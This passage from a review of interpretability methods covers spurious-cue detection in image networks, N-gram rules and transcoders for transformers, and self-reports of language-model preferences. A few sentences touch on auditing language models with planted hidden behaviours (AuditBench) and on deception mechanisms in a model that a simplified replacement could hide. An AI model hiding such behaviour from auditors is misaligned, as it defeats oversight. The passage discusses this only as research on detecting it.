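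To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many it then reassigned to the class. They called a network spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every signal and class. Anyone who already suspects a particular signal can run this check without an explanation method.

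They then tested three types of explanation:

- Heat maps mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative values while working backwards through the network.
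- TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as the wrist, that the analyst defines with example images.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a test image. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on a linear mimic of each network. The mimics' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs.

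### Known and unknown signals

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The first three columns of scores below compare heat maps of hand X-rays containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The last column compares the maps that a spurious and a normal network produce for the same ordinary X-rays, the only comparison available to an engineer who has no images with the signal.

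| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it | Ordinary X-rays, tag network and normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of networks that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of networks that relied on it (0.71). An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the network used it. None of the methods located the blur well when compared with the known ideal map.

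Guided Backprop was best at detecting the tag but also gave the strongest false alarms on the hand X-rays. Earlier studies found that maps from methods of this type don't depend on the network's upper layers, which may explain both results.

The last column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of ordinary images would not reveal the fault. But by their own rule of thumb, most of these scores show only weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. Maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and the score has no baseline for that. The stronger reason for their conclusion is that a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

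TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the analyst tested each as a concept. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the analyst tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. An automatic method that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

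For a tagged test image, influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top if the network relied on the tag. But an engineer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice that the top results shared the tag. A standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image, even improved for networks that relied on the tag, so it could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

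### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for deployment) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
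|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations, only TCAV scores led participants to clearly reject the spurious models, and only when participants had the warning. The warning alone didn't help, since people who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4 and the normal model a 3.

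The results are slightly better for explanations than this summary suggests. Among people who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious models 3 and the normal ones 4, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations may have made the first group uneasy, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer with mild doubts might still approve the model.

Heat maps that score better on faithfulness measures are not necessarily more useful to people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reported experiments with 1,150 people in which none of the usual measures predicted when heat maps would be useful in practice.

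### A detector that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They showed that heat maps of random noise could score above 0.96 on all the measures they borrowed from Adebayo and colleagues. They proposed testing instead whether a trained classifier can identify spurious networks from their explanations alone.

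The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognize simple shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the overall score first, then the score on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it marked.

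| Dataset and signal | Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
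| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

The explanations contain information about the fault, even for images without the signal, though Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see this information. They also built artificial heat maps that highlighted exactly what a spurious network should rely on. With these maps, the detector did no better than chance on the images used for the second number. Its near-perfect results with real maps of 3D shapes must therefore come from something other than a highlighted signal. Learning the false cue may slightly change how a network processes every image.

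The detector had learned from 140 networks with known labels, whereas a person looking at one network's heat maps has nothing to compare them with. Each detector also trained on networks with the same signal it later had to detect, so the signal was unknown only in a limited sense. An engineer building a detector for a hospital's network would have to guess the signal and train many networks with and without it. It would be much easier to add the suspected signal to some images and see whether the predictions change.

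### Bright pixels and learned cues

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested a well-known success of heat maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that heat maps highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and concluded that the network relied on it. Clark and colleagues wondered whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

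Researchers trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group's training images had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second group's had it on half of each, and the third group's had none. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on test images watermarked in the same proportions as its training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on those balanced images.

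The heat maps barely reflected this difference. With all five methods, pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue or irrelevant in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

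Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed the same, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. As with the age bins in the previous section, an arbitrary choice of coding changed the explanation.

These networks depended on the watermark less completely than Adebayo's did on the tag, so a stronger dependence might show up more clearly. The 2% to 3% effect was also statistically significant for every method. This fits Cardozo and colleagues' results, since a trained detector can pick up a small, consistent difference that a person would miss among much larger differences between pictures.

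### What SHAP-like scores can't determine

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies to methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the features' scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction.
- *Linearity*: if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

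SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the case in question and another way elsewhere, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. Under these conditions, inferring the model's behavior from the scores may be no more accurate than random guessing.

Suppose two lending models use only one feature, an applicant's debts as a percentage of income. Both predict a 10% risk of default for a reference applicant with debts of 20%, and a 30% risk for an applicant with debts of 40%. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the two predictions (completeness), so debts get +20 points in both models. In the first model, risk rises steadily by one point for each percentage point of debt. In the second, it rises to 40% at debts of 35%, then falls by two points for each further percentage point.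 If the applicant reduces her debts from 40% to 39% of income, her predicted risk falls to 29% in the first model and rises to 32% in the second. Her SHAP score is the same in both, so she can't use it to tell whether reducing her debts will lower her predicted risk.

The theorem describes the worst case. A particular network may be smooth enough for its scores to be a good guide, but the scores alone don't show whether it is. The theorem also doesn't cover every method in these tests. Plain gradients, for instance, are not complete, so their failure to locate the blur is an experimental finding. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic result for very simple functions with a group of correlated features, but shows that scoring the whole group together can avoid the problem.

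The lending question is easy to settle by changing the debts to 39% and running the model again. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. This approach can also show whether an image model depends on a watermark, but only if someone thinks to test for the watermark.

### Searching for the signal automatically

One way to find possible spurious signals is to look for patterns across many explanations. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters a network's heat maps for a person to inspect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggled when features were complex or when very few images broke the false pattern. The method in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) groups heat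 maps more precisely on five image datasets, but it first trains a separate network to predict the suspected attribute, so the analyst must already have one in mind. Results for sound are more encouraging. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) grouped the moments that classifiers relied on and found, for example, a classifier that used laughter to recognize applause. A person still has to listen to the groups and judge which are faults.

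*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates that judgement for image networks. It flags a concept as spurious if the network relies on it for a class but the two rarely appear together in a broad collection of images. The result depends on that collection. If one hospital supplied all the X-rays of a disease, the hospital's tag would look like a legitimate sign of that disease.

Another approach is to automate the experiments. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language model tools to generate and edit images and run them through a vision network. The agent guesses what the network relies on, tests the guess and writes a conclusion. It then checks this conclusion on new images generated with and without the supposed cue, and starts again if the network's scores don't differ as expected.

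Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on beaches. For strong dependencies, a judge model chose the agent's descriptions over those of each of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage. On ten further models with two cues each, the agent found both cues 80% of the time when the model needed both, but only 20% of the time when either was enough. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stopped looking after finding the first.

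The agent also found cues that nobody had planted. YOLOv8, a network for detecting objects in traffic, gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk. That is a plausible fault for a self-driving car, and the evidence for it comes from the network's responses to new images rather than from a heat map. However, the agent can only test cues that it proposes and that the image generator can draw, and it did worse on planted cues that contradicted common associations. Li and colleagues built the agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so a current model might do considerably better.

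*UNBOX* (2026) searches with even less access, using only a classifier's output probabilities to refine text prompts for an image generator. Experiments also worked best in *AuditBench* (2026), which gave an investigating agent 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Tools that look inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers.

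Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The planted dependencies in Li and colleagues' 130 models, for instance, come from a rule that lowers an object detector's score when the cue is absent, not from training on biased pictures. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that for language models, too, it is unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

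### What a simple outcome model would need

A readable model exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia records because asthma was one of the columns, but an image has no column for a hospital tag. Each hand X-ray in Adebayo and colleagues' study had 299 × 299 pixels, so a linear formula trained on them would have 89,401 weights for each class. If the tag were always in the same place, a plot of the weights might show a patch of large values. A blur would be much harder to find this way, because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours and hardly changes the average brightness.

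The analyst could add a column that measures background sharpness. A tree with a single split would then probably separate the blurred class from the others, and anyone could read the result. But an analyst who thinks of measuring sharpness already suspects the blur. The simple model has the same weakness as TCAV, which finds only the concepts that somebody supplies.

Hospital records can supply some of these columns even when no one suspects a particular fault. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network meant to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Before anyone trains an image network, an outcome model trained on the scanner, hospital and date of each image could show that the scanner predicts fractures. This wouldn't prove that the network uses the scanner, although networks often rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. The analyst could test this by checking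 how well the network separates fractured from healthy hips among images from the same scanner.

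## Language models described by word statistics and simplified copies

Text, like images, has no ready-made columns for a simple model to use. But when a language model predicts the next word, anyone who has its training text can count how often each word followed a given phrase. If these counts reproduce a prediction, an analyst can see which phrases the prediction might have come from.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how many of a transformer's predictions these counts can match. An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens (words or parts of words), and an N-gram rule predicts the last token from the ones before it. Nguyen mainly used TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The complex learner was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 160 million parameters. Nguyen repeated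 the main experiments on Wikipedia with a transformer of 1.4 billion parameters.

### Building the rules

An ordinary N-gram rule looks for exact copies of the last few tokens. Nguyen's rules can do one of three things with each of the last seven tokens:

- keep it, so that a matching passage must have the same token in that place
- drop it, as if it had never been in the text
- replace it with a wildcard, which matches any single token

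The rule then finds every matching passage in the training text and calculates

probability of token t = matches followed by t / all matches

One of the test stories contains the words "Roxy loved to climb". To predict the word after "loved to", one rule keeps the full stop before "Roxy", replaces "Roxy" with a wildcard and keeps "loved to". It pools all sentences that start with a single token followed by "loved to". Dropping "Roxy" instead would make the rule match a full stop directly followed by "loved to", which hardly ever occurs. The rule and the transformer both give "play" as the most likely next word. The story continues with "climb", so the rule matches the transformer's prediction even though that prediction is wrong.

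To find the best rule for a prediction, Nguyen compares the whole list of probabilities and not only the top word. The measure is

d = ½ Σ |model's probability for t − rule's probability for t|

This is the share of probability that would have to move between words to turn one prediction into the other. The figures in the table are invented, for an example in which only four words can come next. An asterisk stands for the wildcard.

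| Next word | Transformer | Rule ". * loved to" | Rule "to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| play | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| help | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| climb | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| go | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Distance from transformer | – | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first rule is closer, so it becomes the description of this prediction. Nguyen repeats this search over several hundred rules at every position in the test text.

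### How often the best rule agrees

Top-1 agreement is the percentage of positions where the rule and the transformer have the same most likely token. The table shows how agreement varies with the rules available and the number of tokens they can use.

| Rules available | TinyStories, 1 token | TinyStories, up to 4 | TinyStories, up to 7 | Wikipedia, up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 30.0% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
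| Keep or drop | 30.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Exact endings only | 30.0% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Longest exact ending, no choice | 30.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 43.9% |

When Nguyen chose the rule with the smallest maximum gap on any single token, rather than the one with the smallest total distance, agreement rose to 79% on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

These figures are high partly because Nguyen picks the best rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. Only the last row is a forecast, because it always uses the longest ending of the text that also occurs in the training data, regardless of what the transformer predicted. On TinyStories, choosing among exact endings with hindsight adds 9 points to the forecast's score. Allowing rules with dropped tokens and wildcards adds another 12, but Nguyen has no method for choosing among those rules in advance. Nguyen therefore calls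 the rules descriptions of the transformer's predictions rather than explanations.

A large enough set of rules could also match by luck. With one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each giving its word a probability of 100%, some rule would always agree with the transformer's top choice. Nguyen therefore also reports the distance, which would be large for such rules whenever the transformer considers several words plausible. The average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. Some of this fall is automatic, because adding rules can only bring the best one closer. A distance of 0.27 means that, on average, even the best rule puts more than a quarter of the probability on different tokens than the transformer does. Later in Roxy's story, the transformer's top choice after "She" was "would", while the closest rule's was "climb".

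Still, the rules match the transformer on more than the easy cases. The transformer predicted the real next token 69.6% of the time, so to agree with it 78% of the time, the rules must also have matched at least a quarter of its wrong predictions.

In a separate comparison on TinyStories, agreement hardly changed with the size of the transformer. It was 77.9% for a model with 160 million parameters and 78.2% for one with 1.4 billion, although the larger model was more accurate. Both models are tiny by current standards. Nguyen expects that no set of literal phrases could account for a model's response to a request such as one for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Even in a children's story, a rule limited to seven tokens can't use a name that last appeared a paragraph earlier.

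### From simple rules to complex ones

Nguyen also tracked how the distances changed during training. At first, the transformer's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. They later moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer, but kept approaching those that use six or seven. This resembles the way image networks learn easy examples first.

The same idea led to a test for overfitting. Developers normally detect overfitting by checking whether a model gets worse on text held out from training. Nguyen instead cut the training text into short pieces and measured the model's loss when given only the last few tokens. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on TinyStories for ten epochs, this loss eventually began rising while the loss on full training passages kept falling. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorize long passages and losing the statistics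 of short phrases, which it needs for new text. With short contexts, the losses on training and held-out text were almost the same, so the training text alone is enough to detect the overfitting. Nguyen shows this for one deliberately overtrained model, and the signal may be less clear in others.

To find out when rules fit well, Nguyen trained five copies of the smaller transformer on the same stories in different orders and compared what they predicted would follow about 6,000 seven-token phrases. When the copies agreed, a rule based on an exact ending usually came close to all their predictions, even for some phrases that were rare in the training text. No single rule could fit all the copies when they disagreed. An analyst can therefore forecast which predictions a rule will probably match, but not which rule will match them. This requires training the model several times, which few people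 could afford to do with a large one.

### Simplifying a transformer from the inside

The N-gram rules use only the transformer's outputs. Researchers who can look inside a model often simplify its internal values and interpret what remains. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified one part of a trained transformer, left the rest unchanged, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's on familiar and new data.

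The part they simplified was attention, which moves information between positions in a text. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that position. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and made three kinds of copy:

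- The first kept only the few directions along which the vectors varied most.
- The second replaced each vector with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres.
- The third gave all the attention to the best-matching position. This needs no training data.

In one task, the model had to choose the right closing bracket for one that had opened at least ten positions earlier. The sequences had 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The original transformer had two layers and 32-dimensional keys and queries. It was always right on nesting patterns it had seen in training, almost always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

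A copy with only four of the 32 directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost always right. Someone who studied only this copy would have concluded that the transformer had learned its training patterns without learning how nesting works in general. The familiar test sequences were also shorter than most, but the gap between familiar and new patterns remained when Friedman and colleagues compared sequences of similar length.

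The third kind of copy made the opposite error. It was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper sequences and matched it everywhere else. A simplified copy can therefore make a model look better or worse at generalizing than it is, depending on the simplification.

The small copies often confused a bracket with one two levels away. This suggests that they preserved whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, a prominent feature of the keys and queries, but blurred the finer differences between depths. The analysts had chosen which directions to keep using sequences at most ten deep. If the transformer uses other directions to separate depths 11 and 12, those directions would have varied little in the sample and been among the first removed. Friedman and colleagues think that including deeper sequences in the sample might help, but a feature can matter for generalization even if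 it accounts for little of the variation.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character. They simplified one attention head at a time and tested the resulting copies on new Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go code. The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages, however many directions the researchers kept.

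The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can usually predict from the characters just before them. It was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. One head was especially important for repeated words. It appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes whatever followed it more likely. When the copy kept 16 of this head's 64 directions, it agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

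These percentages include only characters that the original predicted correctly. Every disagreement is therefore a mistake by the copy, and the test could not detect a copy that generalized better than the original. The drop from 75% to 61% is more informative because both figures are restricted in the same way.

Some kinds of new data caused no gap. The copies matched the original about as well on deeply nested Java functions as on shallower ones, perhaps because programmers' code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another task, turning short commands into sequences of actions, there was no gap for commands that used one verb in new combinations and a small one for longer sequences. As with the linear mimic of house prices, agreement on familiar data did not establish how the two models would compare on new data. All these transformers were small, and Friedman and colleagues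 suspect that simplifying a group of heads at once could produce larger gaps.

### Checking a stand-in before using it

As a precaution, an analyst can test a stand-in on the task it is needed for. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, using small language models as stand-ins for expensive ones. Methods such as LIME and SHAP may need 1,000 altered copies of a text to explain one answer. Explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100, so Liu and colleagues run the altered copies through a cheaper model.

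They first use a sample of up to 50 inputs from the task to measure how well each model's explanations predict the expensive model's answers to altered texts. The cheap model passes if its explanations are, on average, at least 90% as good as the expensive model's own. Then, for each new input, they check that the two models give the same answer. Across 12 language models, this procedure cut costs by 88% and kept more than 90% of the fidelity.

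The 90% figure is partly a result of the test, which rejects simple models that fall below that level. The second check is also weak by itself, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The first check addresses this problem more directly, but only for the task the sample came from. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest repeating that check whenever the inputs change.

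### Sparse replacement models

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position separately. Individual neurons in these blocks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable substitute for the blocks, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It has up to 10 million units, called features, but only around a hundred are active at a time. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

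Training minimizes

Σ (transcoder's output − MLP's output)² + λ × (penalty on active features)

where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. The transcoder is thus a mimic of the network's intermediate values, not only of its final answers. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

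Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with their largest transcoder and left the attention layers in place. This *replacement model* had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Nguyen's 79% covers easy tokens too, so the two figures aren't comparable. Small errors also build up in the replacement model, since each layer receives the slightly wrong outputs of the layers before it.

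To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version. They fix the attention patterns to those of the original and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, so the output exactly matches the original's. This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the correction terms absorb everything the transcoder misses.

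Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the calculation goes through features and how much through corrections, using two scores that range from 0 to 1. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. The *completeness score* gives partial credit when features account for most of the input to a step. In one example, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

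Results from 2026 vary widely:

- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, a much narrower range of text than Ameisen and colleagues used.
- *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters.
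- *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.62 and 0.90 on 100 prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions.

The models and prompts differ too much for these figures to show whether replacement models are improving. The last two also don't measure how many predictions a replacement reproduces. A score of 0.8 means most of the influence in the corrected version runs through features, but the output could still be wrong without the corrections.

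### Do the features belong to the model?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a simpler method that keeps only the most active of the original neurons in each layer, for example 64, and passes their combined output through a small trained correction. The transcoders reproduced the blocks' outputs more closely, but the simpler method came closer to the original model's next-word probabilities across several families of models. Some of what the transcoders had learned to reproduce evidently made little difference to the predictions.

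Many of the features also depended on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, from different random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. About half of these each corresponded to a single neuron of the original model.

They then compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that corresponded to single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. If a feature disappears when the transcoder is retrained and doesn't match how the block responds, its label may describe the transcoder better than the language model. The unstable weights in some linear mimics may likewise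 describe the mimics better than the models they copy.

The remaining features can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features for common two-word phrases such as "social security", which single neurons in ordinary models almost never represent cleanly. They are unsure whether the language model itself represents these phrases this way. Their test of small changes could also miss similarities that appear only under larger changes.

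### What a replacement model can miss

Ameisen and colleagues give examples where their method fails. In one, a text mentions Aunt Sally, and when the word "Aunt" appears again, the model predicts "Sally". The analysis shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. It doesn't show why attention selected that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The reason is probably that "Aunt" came before it. The same kind of copying caused the largest gap in Friedman and colleagues' code models.

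In another example, the model refused a request for malware disguised with irregular capitals and scrambled letters. The correction terms accounted for almost everything at the disguised words, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. They point out that the request was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, and that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could fail badly on other inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the 50% figure comes from short passages similar to the transcoder's training data. They consider the existing tests on unfamiliar or adversarial text inadequate.

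Barez and colleagues are most concerned that people will find no sign of a mechanism in a replacement model and wrongly conclude that the original lacks it too. For example, a replacement may have no mechanism that produces deception even though the original has one, because two models can produce the same outputs by different calculations. High agreement between their outputs gives little protection if the mechanism affects only one prompt in a thousand. The opposite error is also possible, because a replacement can contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

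Researchers can test for that second error by intervening in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues used their analysis to predict how strongly one feature influences another, then suppressed the first feature in the original and measured the effect. The rank correlation between prediction and effect was 0.72. When they made the same change in the original and in the corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined how Llama 3.1 8B does addition, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. When they removed the contributions of the transcoder features that matched those neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

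Those experiments all start from a known feature. If the replacement model lacks the mechanism, there is no feature to suppress, and the team has to look for signs of deception in the original model's behavior.

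## Language models' choices: fitted weights compared with self-reports

People now let language models make choices for them, such as which hotel room to book. To find out what drives those choices, an analyst can fit a formula to them, much as Nguyen matched N-gram rules to next-word predictions. The analyst can also ask the model for its reasons, which isn't possible with an image network. The reasons the model gives often differ from those the formula suggests.

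### Formulas fitted to human judges

Psychologists were fitting formulas to people's decisions long before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the scores. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses in the fitting, so each formula imitates the psychologist's judgements.

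Of the 29 formulas, 25 diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologist each one imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

Goldberg explains this with an equation that, in simplified form, is

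judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × R + nonlinear skill

R is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula's, typically 0.77. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days. These lapses lower R and reduce the formula's 0.31 to 0.24. The psychologists' skill at reading combinations of scores, which a linear formula misses, adds back only about 0.04.

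Goldberg thought it somewhat inappropriate to use such formulas to explain how clinicians think. In an earlier experiment that Goldberg cites, people learned to judge objects by a rule based on combinations of size, shape and colour. One person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a linear formula fitted to those judgements correlated 0.89, although the rule was not linear. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes calls formulas derived from a judge's predictions "improper" because their weights are not the ones that best predict the outcome.

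### Giving a model known preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave language models known preferences, so that they could check both the fitted weights and the models' own reports against those preferences. They invented 100 agents who each faced one kind of decision. For example, Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each agent, without showing the models the weights.

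Each model then made 50 new choices for every agent, 5,000 in total. Plunkett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each agent's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅

Each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range. Each w is a weight to estimate, and w₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option is labelled A.

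For example, suppose condo sizes span 1,000 square feet and ceiling heights span 4 feet. Condo A is 300 square feet larger than B, so d₁ is 0.3, but its ceiling is 2 feet lower, so d₂ is −0.5. If the weights are 4 for size and 2 for height, and w₀ is zero, the log-odds are 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of choosing A.

The regression infers the weights from the choices. If the model switches to B once A's ceiling is more than 2.4 feet lower, then 0.3 of the size range matters as much as 0.6 of the height range, so size must have twice the weight of height. The switching point gives only this ratio. The overall scale of the weights depends on how consistently the model chooses.

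The fitted weights correlated with the agents' real weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had largely worked. To collect self-reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, instead of which option they preferred. Each request was a separate conversation, so a model could not infer its weights from its earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each agent.

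They then trained the models to report the weights more accurately. They used the real weights of 50 agents as examples and tested on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. Finally, they tested whether this training carried over to 100 agents who had not appeared in the fine-tuning. For these agents, the models had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The table shows the correlation between reported and fitted weights.

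| Weights reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after self-report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences for new agents | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after self-report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

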